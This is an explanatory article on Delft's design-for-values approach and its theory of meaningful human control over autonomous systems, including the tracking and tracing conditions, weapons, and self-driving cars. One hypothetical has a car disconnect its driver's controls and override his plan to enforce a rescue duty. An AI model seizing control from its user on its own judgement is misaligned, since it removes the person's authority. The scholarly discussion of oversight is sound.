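# The Delft Design for Values Institute and meaningful human control

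## The institute and the origins of designing for values

The Delft Design for Values Institute is a joint institute of five faculties at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands. It promotes design for values, an approach in which designers treat moral values such as safety, privacy and justice as requirements that a product, service or system must meet from the start. The approach is based on the view that technology is not neutral. Designers partly determine how people will behave with a device when they decide what it makes easy or difficult, and regulators can change little after it launches.

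The five faculties, out of eight at the university, are Architecture and the Built Environment; Civil Engineering and Geosciences; Electrical Engineering, Mathematics and Computer Science; Industrial Design Engineering; and Technology, Policy and Management. The institute's long-term goal, according to its mission statement, is for every Delft engineer, researcher and student to be able to design for values and account for the choices this involves. Day to day, the institute mostly connects people and spreads the approach. Other groups at the university, which shared some of the institute's people and ideas, did much of the Delft research on human control over machines.

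The institute opened in March 2017, and a participating researcher wrote TU Delft's blog post *Joining Design for Values Institute* (2017) the same day. Jeroen van den Hoven, professor of ethics and technology, was its first scientific director. In December 2022 the institute announced a second term, from 2023 to 2027, with the philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel as director. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public decision about what happens after 2027.

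Under van de Poel, the institute began to focus on one value at a time, first justice in 2023–2024 and then human autonomy in 2024–2025. The institute's *Annual Themes* page lists no later themes. In TU Delft's *Strive for justice in technological design*, van de Poel explained that the institute chose justice because designers have somewhat neglected it, while they already give safety, sustainability and privacy plenty of attention. In 2026, much of the institute's activity took place in special interest groups, on subjects including dignity and teaching, and in small "seed" projects.

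### Value sensitive design

The approach grew out of value sensitive design, a method that Batya Friedman and colleagues in human–computer interaction developed for taking human values into account throughout the design of technology. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, dates the method to the 1980s, while the method's own website, *About VSD*, dates it to the 1990s.

A team that follows Friedman's method moves back and forth between conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. A hospital records system can illustrate this. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) takes the example from the computer ethicist Helen Nissenbaum.

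In the conceptual investigation, designers identify whom the system affects and clarify what the values at stake mean. Doctors and nurses are direct stakeholders because they use the system. Patients are indirect stakeholders because it holds their private information, even though they may never use it. The designers might take privacy to mean that only authorised staff can open a given field of the record. A critic might answer that privacy is control over information about oneself, in which case the system should by default give access only to the patient.

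In the empirical investigation, the team interviews and observes nurses and patients to learn how they understand privacy and what they would give up for it, and later studies how they use the finished product. In the technical investigation, the team examines which features of the existing database help or hinder privacy, and whether another mechanism, such as a log of everyone who has opened a file, would protect it better.

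### Values as requirements

Van den Hoven added a way to express values in engineers' own vocabulary. His profile at the University of Amsterdam describes moral values as "non-functional requirements" that engineers can break down and specify. A functional requirement is something a system must do, such as store a record, while a non-functional requirement is a quality it must have while doing so, such as reliability. Engineers have long broken vague qualities like reliability into parts they can test. If privacy is a requirement of the same kind, a team that ignores it has delivered a faulty system.

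Designing for values also had a philosophical motive. In *Designing in Ethics* (2017), Van den Hoven complains that applied ethicists usually take a situation with two options, A and B, and ask which one a person should choose. He would rather ask how to redesign the situation so that it includes an option C that meets all the ethical requirements. He finds a precedent in John Rawls, whose principles of justice can be read as requirements for designing institutions. He also remarks that repeating Kant's view on lying does not help make business more honest.

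He held several posts from which he could promote the idea. According to Stanford HAI's *Jeroen van den Hoven*, he was founding scientific director of the 4TU.Centre for Ethics and Technology from 2007 to 2013, and he founded the Dutch Research Council's programme on responsible innovation and chaired it until 2016. Responsible innovation is the policy idea that researchers and companies should deal with the social and ethical consequences of an innovation while they can still change it. He now directs the Delft Digital Ethics Centre, according to WHO's *Professor Jeroen van den Hoven*.

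In 2015 van den Hoven, Pieter Vermaas and van de Poel published the *Handbook of Ethics, Values, and Technological Design*, which covers the theory, individual values such as privacy, and fields of application from architecture to information technology. It also includes a critical chapter by Janet Davis and Lisa Nathan on the limits of value sensitive design. The Delft Design for Values Institute scheduled the introduction of a second edition for its research day on 1 December 2026.

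### The values hierarchy

Engineers who treat a value such as "welfare" as a requirement still need a way to translate it into a number on a drawing. Van de Poel's 2013 chapter *Translating values into design requirements* offers a tool for this, the values hierarchy, which has values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom.

His example is housing for laying hens. The first designers of battery cages worked to economic requirements, such as eggs per hen and feed per egg. Later they also had to respect animal welfare, which meant somebody had to work out what welfare is for a hen. *Chapter 20 Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2023), an online summary of the chapter, credits ethologists, who study how animals behave in natural conditions, with finding that hens need to lay in a nest, scratch, bathe in dust and rest on a perch.

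The norms follow from these needs and prescribe what the design should achieve: a hen should have enough living space, and there should be a nest. The last step turns each norm into something an inspector can measure. For living space, the requirements in van de Poel's example are at least 450 cm² of floor per hen and a height of at least 40 cm over at least 65% of the area. A floor of 450 cm² is roughly 72% of a sheet of A4 paper.

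Designers can also read the hierarchy upwards by asking what each element is for. The 450 cm² requirement is there to provide living space, and living space is there for welfare, which people pursue for its own sake. This is useful when a designer inherits a list of requirements and nobody remembers the reasons for them.

None of the steps down is a deduction. "Enough living space" does not entail 450 cm² rather than 500, and the European Union did later change its minimum. *Comparison housing systems laying hens* (van Niekerk and van Horne, 2009) lists the minimums under Directive 1999/74: 550 cm² per hen in conventional cages, 750 in "enriched" cages and 1,111 in housing without cages. Including the earlier 450, one value and one norm have led to four different minimums, the largest about two and a half times the smallest.

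Van de Poel proposes two tests for a specification. Each norm must be a fitting response to the value, and the norms together must be sufficient. A cage with 450 cm² per hen and no nest meets the space requirement but fails the second test.

Before any of this, designers have to settle what the value means. Van de Poel distinguishes conceptualisation, which clarifies a value in general, from specification, which works out what the value requires in a particular context and so depends on knowledge of that context. He uses a health app to show how different conceptions of privacy lead to different designs. If privacy is secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If privacy is control, the app needs an interface where users decide who sees what and can change their minds later. If privacy is what Nissenbaum calls contextual integrity, information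 should flow only in ways that suit the setting, so the designers must first find out which flows patients consider proper (to the doctor, say, but not to the employer) and build those rules in.

When van de Poel lectured on the hierarchy in Delft in 2018, an audience member asked whether a designer who cares about animal welfare should design a battery cage at all. Van de Poel granted that his approach does not address what to design. This seems a serious limit, because the hierarchy starts from a brief that someone else has written, and the moral mistake may be in that brief.

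There is also little evidence for the approach. In his 2024 chapter, van de Poel admits that there are few good examples of a team applying it to several values from start to finish, with a systematic evaluation afterwards. He also admits that there are no good methods for checking whether a design embeds the intended values.

### Whose values count

Noëmi Manders-Huits raised a more basic objection, about the top of the hierarchy, in *What Values in Design?* (2011). She argued that value sensitive design lacks an explicit ethical theory. Interviews and surveys show designers what stakeholders value, but not which of those values ought to count or which should give way when two conflict. A designer who infers the answers from what stakeholders value is drawing a conclusion about what should be from facts about what is, which philosophers call the naturalistic fallacy.

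The Delft reply distinguishes social acceptance from moral acceptability. A design has social acceptance if the relevant stakeholders accept it, and it is morally acceptable if it respects all the relevant moral values. A design can have one without the other. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *What is Design for Values?* gives the example of stakeholders who hold racist values. Such values should play no part in the design because nobody can justify them morally.

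Van de Poel recommends collective moral deliberation rather than leaving this sorting to designers alone. He also notes that Alan Borning and Michael Muller made nearly the opposite complaint, that value sensitive design relies too much on universal values. He concludes that an approach that has to work amid moral disagreement should not commit to a single moral theory.

This answers the charge that designers must simply accept what stakeholders tell them, but it does not supply the criterion that Manders-Huits found missing. The institute's glossary defines a moral value as any value whose promotion moral reasons support, which is true enough but leaves open which reasons count as moral. Racism is also an easy case, because every serious moral theory condemns it.

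The hens are a harder case because the choice of ethical theory decides the design. A utilitarian might accept a small cage if cheap eggs did people enough good, while someone who believes that animals have rights might accept no cage at all. Deliberation among stakeholders is a poor substitute for choosing a theory, particularly when the hens have the most to lose and cannot take part. Van de Poel himself warns that negotiated compromises tend to favour the powerful and to neglect marginalised groups and future generations. The Delft approach does provide openness, because a designer who writes out the hierarchy shows where the judgements were made, and others can dispute them there. That is a real gain, though it is less than Manders-Huits asked for.

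### Moral overload

People who agree on the values may still find that no available design satisfies them all. A lighter car uses less energy but leaves less scope for heavy safety features such as airbags. Van de Poel lists four ways to handle such conflicts. Designers can put the values on a common scale and choose the design with the best total, or set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets every minimum. They can also respecify a value so that the conflict disappears, or invent something new that avoids it.

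Van den Hoven, Lokhorst and van de Poel (2012), in *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload*, argue that invention can be a moral duty. They start from a definition by Timur Kuran. An agent has a set X of feasible options, and each of her values sets a threshold that an option should reach. The options that reach every threshold form the moral opportunity set:

Xₘ = {x in X : vᵢ(x) ≥ tᵢ for every value i}

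Here vᵢ(x) is the degree to which option x realises value i, and tᵢ is the threshold for that value. If Xₘ is empty, the agent faces moral overload, because every option violates at least one of her values. She may still make a justified choice, but an obligation remains unmet. This "moral residue" is why people feel guilt or regret after a decision they can defend.

The philosopher Ruth Marcus drew a second-order duty from this. People should arrange their lives so that, whenever they ought to do A and ought to do B, they can do both. In symbols, with O for "it ought to be the case that" and M for "it is possible that":

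O((OA and OB) → M(A and B))

Kuran's remedies were to lower a threshold temporarily, to avoid such choices, or to revise one's values. The Delft paper adds a fourth, which is to enlarge the set of feasible options. Because what is feasible depends on the available technology, two obligations that cannot both be met with one technology may both be met with another. If only one technology would make it possible to meet both, the duty to make this possible becomes a duty to look for that technology.

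One of the paper's examples is cameras in public places. A city ought to keep its streets safe and respect the privacy of the people in them, but with ordinary cameras it has to choose between the two. According to the paper, "smart" cameras, whose architecture restricts the flow of personal data, allow the city to do both.

Suppose a city's camera system blurs every face and releases the original footage only on a judge's order. This may well be enough to protect privacy if privacy is contextual integrity. It is not enough if privacy is control, because the passers-by never agreed to anything, or if privacy is secrecy, because the city still holds the footage. Whether the new technology has added anything to the moral opportunity set therefore depends on a prior choice between these conceptions of privacy.

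The premise that T is the only way is also doubtful here. Better street lighting or more patrols might make the streets safe enough. In that case the duty is to widen the options by some means, and the argument gives no special reason to choose engineering. *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload* allows for institutional as well as technical innovation, and acknowledges that a technical solution to a social problem may miss the real problem. It gives the example of world hunger, which is arguably more a matter of distribution than of production. New technology can also create new conflicts. Nuclear power, for example, lowers emissions but leaves waste that lasts for thousands of years.

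*Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic*, a 2021 paper, applies the idea to public health and traces some dilemmas to earlier bad decisions, such as cuts to healthcare budgets. At a minimum, engineers who can foresee a conflict of obligations have some duty to try to prevent it, rather than wait to choose well once it arrives.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Someone has to bear a duty of this kind, but in large technical projects it is often unclear who. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which many people contribute to an outcome but no single contribution seems enough to make anyone responsible for the whole.

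Van den Hoven illustrates it with a river into which many people each tip a little waste. No single act does harm, but together they pollute the water that everyone drinks. It seems unfair to blame any one person, because each share is tiny and nobody meant any harm, yet the damage was foreseeable.

His answer is again to redesign the situation. A law can give each person an enforceable duty not to pollute, and someone who breaks it may then bear full or nearly full responsibility for an outcome to which he physically contributed very little. In the same volume, the political theorist Dennis Thompson similarly proposes that organisations use investigations of past failures to make clear which individuals will answer for future outcomes, and that they make someone responsible for overseeing the new arrangement.

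An autonomous system, a machine or program that carries out tasks without step-by-step human direction, can make the problem worse. Programmers, suppliers, managers and operators each contribute a part, and the system may then behave in a way that none of them foresaw or could have stopped in time. A responsibility gap occurs when a system causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible.

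A responsibility gap exists only if nobody is responsible. If a long enough inquiry would lead to a careless supplier, there is no gap. Compensation doesn't close a gap either, because a manufacturer may have to pay damages under the law even though nobody there did anything blameworthy. The river case suggests that people should assign duties before harm occurs, but an assigned duty is fair only if its holder can carry it out. A supervisor who can neither understand a machine nor stop it is a poor candidate for blame. The Delft philosophers therefore turned to meaningful human control, the kind of control over an autonomous system that keeps people morally responsible for what it does.

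## The 2018 account of meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a campaign about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention after launch. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, coined it when he called on the British government to regulate such weapons, as Wood (2026) recounts. From 2013 Article 36 circulated papers arguing that international law should require meaningful human control over each individual attack. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini credit the group with making human control central to the debate.

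Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, trace the idea of meaningful human control to two premises. A machine should not apply force without any human control, and a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without clearly understanding the situation, does not really have control. A substantial number of states welcomed the phrase, though they had been less receptive to a ban. It left room for some autonomous functions and did not require anyone to define autonomy first. But nobody had said precisely what meaningful human control required, so engineers could not design for it.

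In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio, a philosopher at Delft, and Jeroen van den Hoven set out to supply the missing definition. They followed value sensitive design in writing it as design requirements, and they meant it to apply outside the military too.

### Why a human "in the loop" is not enough

Meeting the common demand for a human "in the loop", who takes part in each of the machine's decisions, does not guarantee control. The person may influence one part of the process while the morally important part happens elsewhere, or may have too little information to judge. For example, an operator who only presses a button when a light comes on has no useful control over the attacks, despite being present at every one.

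Even someone who plays a real causal role may be unable to respond well under pressure, or may misunderstand what the machine can do. Criminal responsibility also usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. If a government simply names an operator as responsible, the blame may be unfair and the courts may not enforce it.

### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven found a stronger notion of control in the debate on free will, which asks how people can be responsible for actions that have causes, such as genes and upbringing. Incompatibilists think responsibility would require a special power to escape those causes, and some conclude that nobody is ever responsible. Compatibilists think people can be responsible for actions with ordinary causes if they have the right kind of control.

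Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on compatibilism without defending it as a general theory. They find it attractive because it does not tie responsibility to a mysterious power that only humans have. On this view, responsibility depends on the kind of process that led to the outcome. A machine can be part of that process, so handing it a decision does not automatically end human responsibility.

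They take their version from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose 1998 book *Responsibility and Control* describes "guidance control". A person has guidance control over an action if the mechanism that leads to it is moderately responsive to reasons and is the person's own. A mechanism here is whatever process produces the action, such as ordinary deliberation or a phobia.

A mechanism is responsive to reasons if, in a broad enough range of circumstances, it would lead the person to recognise a strong reason to act differently and to act on it. Suppose an agoraphobic woman sees from her window that someone in the street needs help. She may agree that she ought to go out but be unable to. Her phobia would keep her indoors despite almost any reason to leave, so she is not responsible for staying.

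To own a mechanism, a person must see, from appropriate evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that other people may react to her morally because of them. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that she is relying on chance, and she cannot blame the coin afterwards. A brainwashed person's behaviour may respond to reasons, but he does not own the mechanism behind it because those reasons are someone else's.

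Fischer and Ravizza were thinking of a single human mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea by treating an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act, so the "system" that has to be under control includes the operators and their interfaces as well as the machine. They turn responsiveness to reasons into the tracking condition and ownership into the tracing condition. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which deals with teams of people and robot swarms, still derives the conditions this way.

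### The tracking condition

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to explain what "respond" means.

Nozick asked what is missing when a belief is true by luck. In the paper's example, someone watching a Wimbledon final leaves the room when Federer is about to beat Nadal. While she makes coffee, it starts to rain, and the BBC switches to last year's final, which had the same players and the same winner. She comes back, sees Federer serve for the match, turns off the television and concludes that he is this year's champion. Play later resumes and he does win. Her belief is true and well grounded, but it isn't knowledge, because she would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

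Nozick's solution was to add conditions about what would happen if things were otherwise. For a weapon that has to detect children at a target, they become:

- If there were no children at the target, the system would not report any.
- If there were children at the target, the system would report them.

In elementary logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so a system that never encountered children would automatically satisfy the second line. Nozick's conditionals are subjunctive: they concern what would happen in situations that may never have arisen, so a good record is not enough to establish them.

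The paper illustrates this with an image classifier from a study by Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues. The system learned to distinguish photographs of wolves and huskies and, according to the paper, classified new pictures without error. But most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background and the husky pictures did not, and the system had learned to detect snow. It would classify a husky in the snow as a wolf, and presumably a wolf on grass as a husky. Neither conditional holds for this system, and its good results conceal this only because wolves and snow happened to appear together in the photographs.

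A system that works with probabilities can still meet the tracking condition, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a reasonable threshold for reliability. But it must track moral reasons as well as facts. If the people at the target turned out to be young men carrying explosives, and this changed what the commander had reason to do, the system's behaviour should change too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a system that fails this test to a person acting under a potent drug, whose mind still causes the behaviour but does not rationally control it.

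The definition requires the reasons to be human but does not specify whose, so they need not be the operator's. A weapon that rejected an order to fire on a hospital could be tracking the reasons of the people who wrote the laws of war. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) point out that what meaningful control requires depends on which reasons of which people a system should track, and that the framework leaves this open. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the condition can still disagree about whether a particular system meets it, because they disagree about the norms it should follow. Noëmi Manders-Huits's complaint that value sensitive design does not say which values ought to count applies here too.

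### The tracing condition

A drunk driver who causes an accident may be too impaired at that moment to respond to any reason. She is still responsible, because she chose to drink when she knew she would be driving. If someone had secretly drugged her tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

Tracing ordinarily connects two moments in one person's life, but with autonomous systems it also has to connect different people. Van den Hoven had earlier considered pilots who rely on collision avoidance systems. A pilot should check beforehand whether the cockpit will let her act as she ought to. If she neglects this and later cannot avoid a collision, she may be responsible for it. But she depends on engineers and inspectors, and if they failed in their duties, the responsibility may be theirs. Designers also have a duty not to make this check unreasonably difficult.

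The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for it.

The same person must meet both requirements. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits very well but feel no responsibility for its use, because they assume that the commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility, but they have had too little training and overrate the weapon. No individual then satisfies the tracing condition, even though nobody intends misuse and people within the organisation collectively have all the necessary knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is arguably a responsibility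 gap.

They therefore see tracing as a way to prevent harm as well as to find a culprit afterwards. A person who knew the weapon's limits and felt answerable for its use would be able and motivated to prevent the harm.

The example does not fit the wording of the condition very well, though. The programmers are surely in a position to understand their responsibility, since they need only think about what they are building. If that is enough to meet the condition, there is no gap. If they must feel responsible, people could escape blame by not caring, which is hard to accept. The condition probably needs a standard in between, such as what a conscientious person in that job would realise.

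### The verdict on weapons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judged that the autonomous weapons of 2018 failed the tracking condition. The weapons could not follow the reasoning that international law requires about military necessity, proportionality and the distinction between combatants and civilians. They also could not adapt to a battlefield where some civilians may appear to have joined the armed resistance. A weapon with these limits that could start an attack there unsupervised would not be under meaningful human control.

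The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that a human operator must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. M. Roorda argues instead that commanders keep sufficient control if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before they deploy the weapon. In Roorda's view, commanders who do this will use the weapon only where it behaves as they intend, and they are clearly to blame if they use it anywhere else.

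Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control an attack from a distance in space and time, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. Citing Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, they list what a general would have to assess before deploying a weapon, including whether it could comply with the law in that place, whether staff could deactivate it immediately and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. A procedure can require the general to know all this without ensuring that she does. They conclude that future weapons might remain under meaningful human control if technology and institutions advance and the weapons are used only in the right kind of operation.

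The disagreement with Asaro may be smaller in practice than it seems. Suppose a school bus drives into the target area after the commander has given the order. If the weapon cannot detect the bus, a person who can call off the attack may be the only part of the system that responds to it. The 2018 account therefore leads to something close to Asaro's rule for weapons that track poorly in unpredictable places. It departs from the rule where the weapon tracks well, or where the commander has good reason to believe that no bus will come.

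### Control in the service of a crime

The account has the uncomfortable consequence that an unlawful attack can be under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war but uses it for an unlawful attack because it will bring a military advantage. They say that this attack satisfies both conditions. The tracing condition holds because she understands the weapon and is plainly culpable. In their view, the tracking condition also holds because the weapon responds to her reasons, although these are the wrong ones, and to the features of the environment that matter to her plan. They accept this result because they regard meaningful human control as necessary but not sufficient for good conduct.

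It is sensible to separate control from goodness, since people can commit crimes with tools they control perfectly. But the example is hard to reconcile with the verdict on weapons, which was that they failed the tracking condition partly because they could not follow the reasoning of international law. The weapon in the example has the same defect but passes, and the main difference is that the commander knows about the defect and exploits it. The word "relevant" in the definition seems to have changed from meaning the reasons that ought to guide an attack to meaning the reasons this commander happens to have.

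Veluwenkamp (2022), also writing at Delft, identified the underlying ambiguity in the word "reasons". A motivating reason is the consideration on which someone acts, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. Later work on the framework had mostly interpreted "reasons" as intentions and plans, that is, as motivating reasons.

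Veluwenkamp argues that this interpretation conflicts with the idea of guidance control, on which the account is based. A drug addict acts on a motivating reason every time she takes the drug, namely her craving and her belief that the drug will satisfy it. If she lacks control, it is because she cannot respond to the good reasons to stop. Guidance control is therefore about normative reasons, and a definition derived from it should be too. If tracking is understood in terms of normative reasons, the commander's unlawful attack fails the tracking condition.

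He then raises a problem for the corrected version. Some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that a reason for one person is equally a reason for everyone. If so, a vehicle's operator and its designer have the same moral reasons to avoid a crash. Whether the vehicle tracks those reasons then cannot show which of the two is responsible, although defenders of the framework had said that tracking helps to identify the people in control.

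Veluwenkamp describes three options for defenders of the account. They can reject agent-neutral reasons, which would conflict with many moral theories. They can return to motivating reasons and find a new justification for the account. Or they can let the tracing condition alone determine who is responsible, which he finds most plausible. This last option would require little change to the 2018 account, because its tracking condition never specified whose reasons count. But the criminal commander would then be responsible for an attack that was not under meaningful human control, so the absence of such control would no longer imply a responsibility gap.

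### When reasons do not settle the matter

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, doubts that systems should track only normative reasons. In one example, a gambling addict tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he intends to lose his child's college fund. He has strong reasons not to go, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. Veluwenkamp could answer that respect for a person's choices is itself a normative reason, and often a strong one. That seems right, but designers would still have to decide how much weight to give that respect.

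Kozlovski's main objection is that even a complete list of good reasons may not determine what to do. He borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but they are not exactly equal in value either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would decide the matter, and for most people it would not. Kozlovski calls this underdetermination and thinks it is common.

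It causes trouble for tracking because a system has to produce some output. Designers could give each reason a numerical weight and let the system calculate the best option, but the weights might not correspond to anything real. Kozlovski imagines an officer who must respond to a mutiny over unpaid wages. She has to weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation, and he considers it absurd to suppose a computer could calculate the ideal punishment.

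The problem for tracing is explanation. Suppose a system recommends giving a donated organ to patient A when the reasons for choosing patient B were just as respectable. A doctor who follows the recommendation may be able to show that it did not rest on bad reasons, and Kozlovski thinks this may be enough to settle whether the doctor deserves blame. But the doctor cannot explain why A received the organ rather than B. Citing A's age would not explain the choice, because other factors favoured B.

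He mentions several possible remedies. Designers could adopt one precise version of a vague standard, or a system could decline to make a recommendation in such cases. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggests that people can commit to one option and so create a new reason for it.

This objection to the 2018 definition is weaker than it first appears. Tracking requires that a system's behaviour would change if the relevant reasons changed, but the reasons need not pick out a single best action. A system that chose one of two acceptable patients could still be tracking if it would have picked the other had the first been unsuitable. The objection has more force as a point about who should choose when the reasons don't settle the matter. If Chang is right that people shape their own lives through such choices, they lose something when a machine makes those choices, even if every choice is defensible.

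### Whether weapons need to track reasons at all

Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, objects that the tracking condition is too strict. He gives the example of a thermostat that keeps his office at 72°F. If a colleague visits who may fall ill in a cold room, Wood has a moral reason to raise the temperature, and the thermostat cannot respond to that reason. He concludes that the thermostat is still under his control and that, if he forgets to adjust it, the failure is his own. Likewise, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air does not control where the bullets land, but he does control the gun and is using it with gross negligence. Wood adds that nothing in international law requires a weapon to track reasons.

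Wood thinks that by setting limits beforehand, people can control even a weapon that nobody can supervise or recall. He describes an anti-tank weapon that can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A competent commander would keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night when the farmers are at home. Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending" because it carries out what a person has decided. A program that recommends targets can be "will-offloading" if the staff simply defer to it, even though a human approves every strike. He excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. He also warns that a demand for direct control over each attack would be a disguised ban, since it would rule out anti-missile systems that armed forces already use.

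Much of this is compatible with the 2018 paper, which also rejects the idea that someone must approve each attack and warns that a human in the loop may control nothing. The paper also allows a reply to the thermostat example, because it defines the system to include its user. The combination of Wood and the thermostat responds to the moral reason when he remembers his colleague and turns up the heating, but not when he forgets.

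The real disagreement is about the gunman who fires blindly into the air. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would presumably say that he has causal control but lacks the rational control that tracking requires, and that he is to blame because of what he understood when he fired. Wood says that he has meaningful control and uses it badly. This is hard to reconcile with Wood's own requirement that users can reasonably foresee what their weapon will do. It also makes control a weaker safeguard. The 2018 account was meant to help avoid unreasonable risks as well as keep someone responsible, but a standard that this gunman meets does not help avoid those risks and only keeps someone responsible.

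Critics have also pointed out that the phrase has several readings. "Human" might refer to the person in charge or to a human style of deciding. On the second reading, a machine with sufficiently good moral judgement could satisfy the tracking condition with no person involved in the decision. This would not be enough for meaningful human control, because the tracing condition always requires a person who understands the system and is answerable for it. Wood accepts that each of the three words can be analysed separately, but he thinks the debate has a common core in the relation between people and what their machines do. In the 2024 introduction, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, writing with Abbink and other colleagues, call the precise meaning of meaningful human control an open question.

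## From definition to engineering requirements and driving tests, 2019 to 2026

The 2018 definition gave engineers two conditions but no method for meeting them. Researchers at Delft worked on this problem in three ventures. The Dutch Research Council partly funded a project on automated driving that ran from 2017 to 2021. AiTech, a research programme on meaningful human control for engineers, computer scientists, designers and philosophers, began in 2018. The Centre for Meaningful Human Control opened in October 2024. Much of the work concerned cars, because drivers were already legally responsible for partly automated vehicles.

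### Proximal and distal reasons

*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) examines what a car that switches between human and automated driving, such as a Tesla with "Autopilot", would have to do to meet the tracking condition.

Traffic psychologists already had a model of control from 1985, in which John Michon divided driving into strategic planning (where to go), tactical manoeuvring (when to overtake) and operational control (steering and braking). On this model, someone who only picks the destination still has a kind of control, even if she doesn't know how the car gets there. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio consider this kind of control too weak. Software also counts as a controller on this model, although nobody can hold software responsible for a crash.

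They borrowed a finer scale from the philosophy of action. A driver may steer right because she wants to leave the motorway, get home, and be rested for work the next day. Her intention to turn the wheel is a "proximal" reason, which is simple and close to the action. Her plan to get home is more "distal", and it affects the car only through many smaller intentions. Traffic laws and social norms are more distal still, and they express the reasons of legislators and society, so the scale also shows whose reasons a car responds to.

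A car may track a driver's proximal reasons but not the driver's more general plans. In 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot failed to detect a lorry crossing its path, and the driver died. Tesla argued that the car had behaved as its limited capabilities allowed and that the driver had not monitored it despite several warnings. The car did respond to his proximal reasons, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But it failed to track his plan to arrive safely, because it did not detect the lorry. It also did not detect that he was unable to intervene, which was a reason to slow down and stop in the emergency lane.

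More automation can therefore sometimes mean more human control. A car that pulls over when its driver stops paying attention serves the driver's plan better than one that relies on the driver to brake.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketch a rule that a car could follow. The car should respond to a proximal reason only if this does not conflict with a more distal one, and otherwise to the most proximal reason available. In their example, John is going home late on autopilot when he comes across a wrecked car, but he would rather drive on. His car disconnects the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over, calls the emergency services and tells him to go and help. It puts the legal duty to rescue ahead of his plan to get home because the duty is the more distal reason.

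They offer this as only one possible policy and leave the choice of reasons to public debate. But a reason's distance is a poor guide to its importance. Suppose John is speeding to hospital with an injured child. His plan to save the child is more distal than his intention to accelerate, but the speed limit is more distal still, so under this policy the car would slow him down. The scale helps designers list the relevant reasons, but they need some other way to rank them. It also places people's actual intentions alongside the norms that ought to guide them, an ambiguity Veluwenkamp later criticised.

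### Four responsibility gaps

A crash like the one in 2016 can leave several questions about responsibility unanswered. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the responsibility gap consists of at least four problems.

A culpability gap, the familiar kind, occurs when nobody deserves blame for the harm. This might happen if a car hit a pedestrian because of a fault that neither its careful designers nor its attentive driver could have foreseen. A gap in moral accountability occurs when people cannot understand or explain their own part in what happened. For example, a doctor who follows the advice of an opaque program may be unable to tell her patient why she chose a treatment.

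The gap in public accountability arises when officials cannot give citizens an explanation they owe them. If a city stops a family's benefits because of a risk score that no official can explain to a court, nobody can answer the family's objections. Finally, a gap in active responsibility exists before any harm occurs, when the people who build or run a system do not recognise that preventing harm is part of their job, as when engineers assume that the driver will deal with every failure.

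These gaps need different remedies. A program that explains its advice would help the doctor but would not make anyone culpable for the unforeseeable crash. A compensation fund for crash victims would not change the engineers' attitude. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore reject purely legal or technical fixes and propose designing the whole arrangement of people, institutions and machines for meaningful human control. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) treats the concept of a responsibility gap as defective and proposes two narrower concepts, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

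### Four properties and a hiring system

In the AiTech paper *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues tried to describe what a system that meets both conditions would look like. They brainstormed solutions, grouped them and arrived at four properties.

One of the paper's two examples is a hiring system for an employer that wants to save money and hire a more diverse staff. Applicants record answers to set questions on video, and software scores them by linking facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice to traits such as creativity. It learned these links from interviews with current employees and their annual performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, and the system lists the applicants who advance. Applicants never see their scores, and nobody receives an explanation of them.

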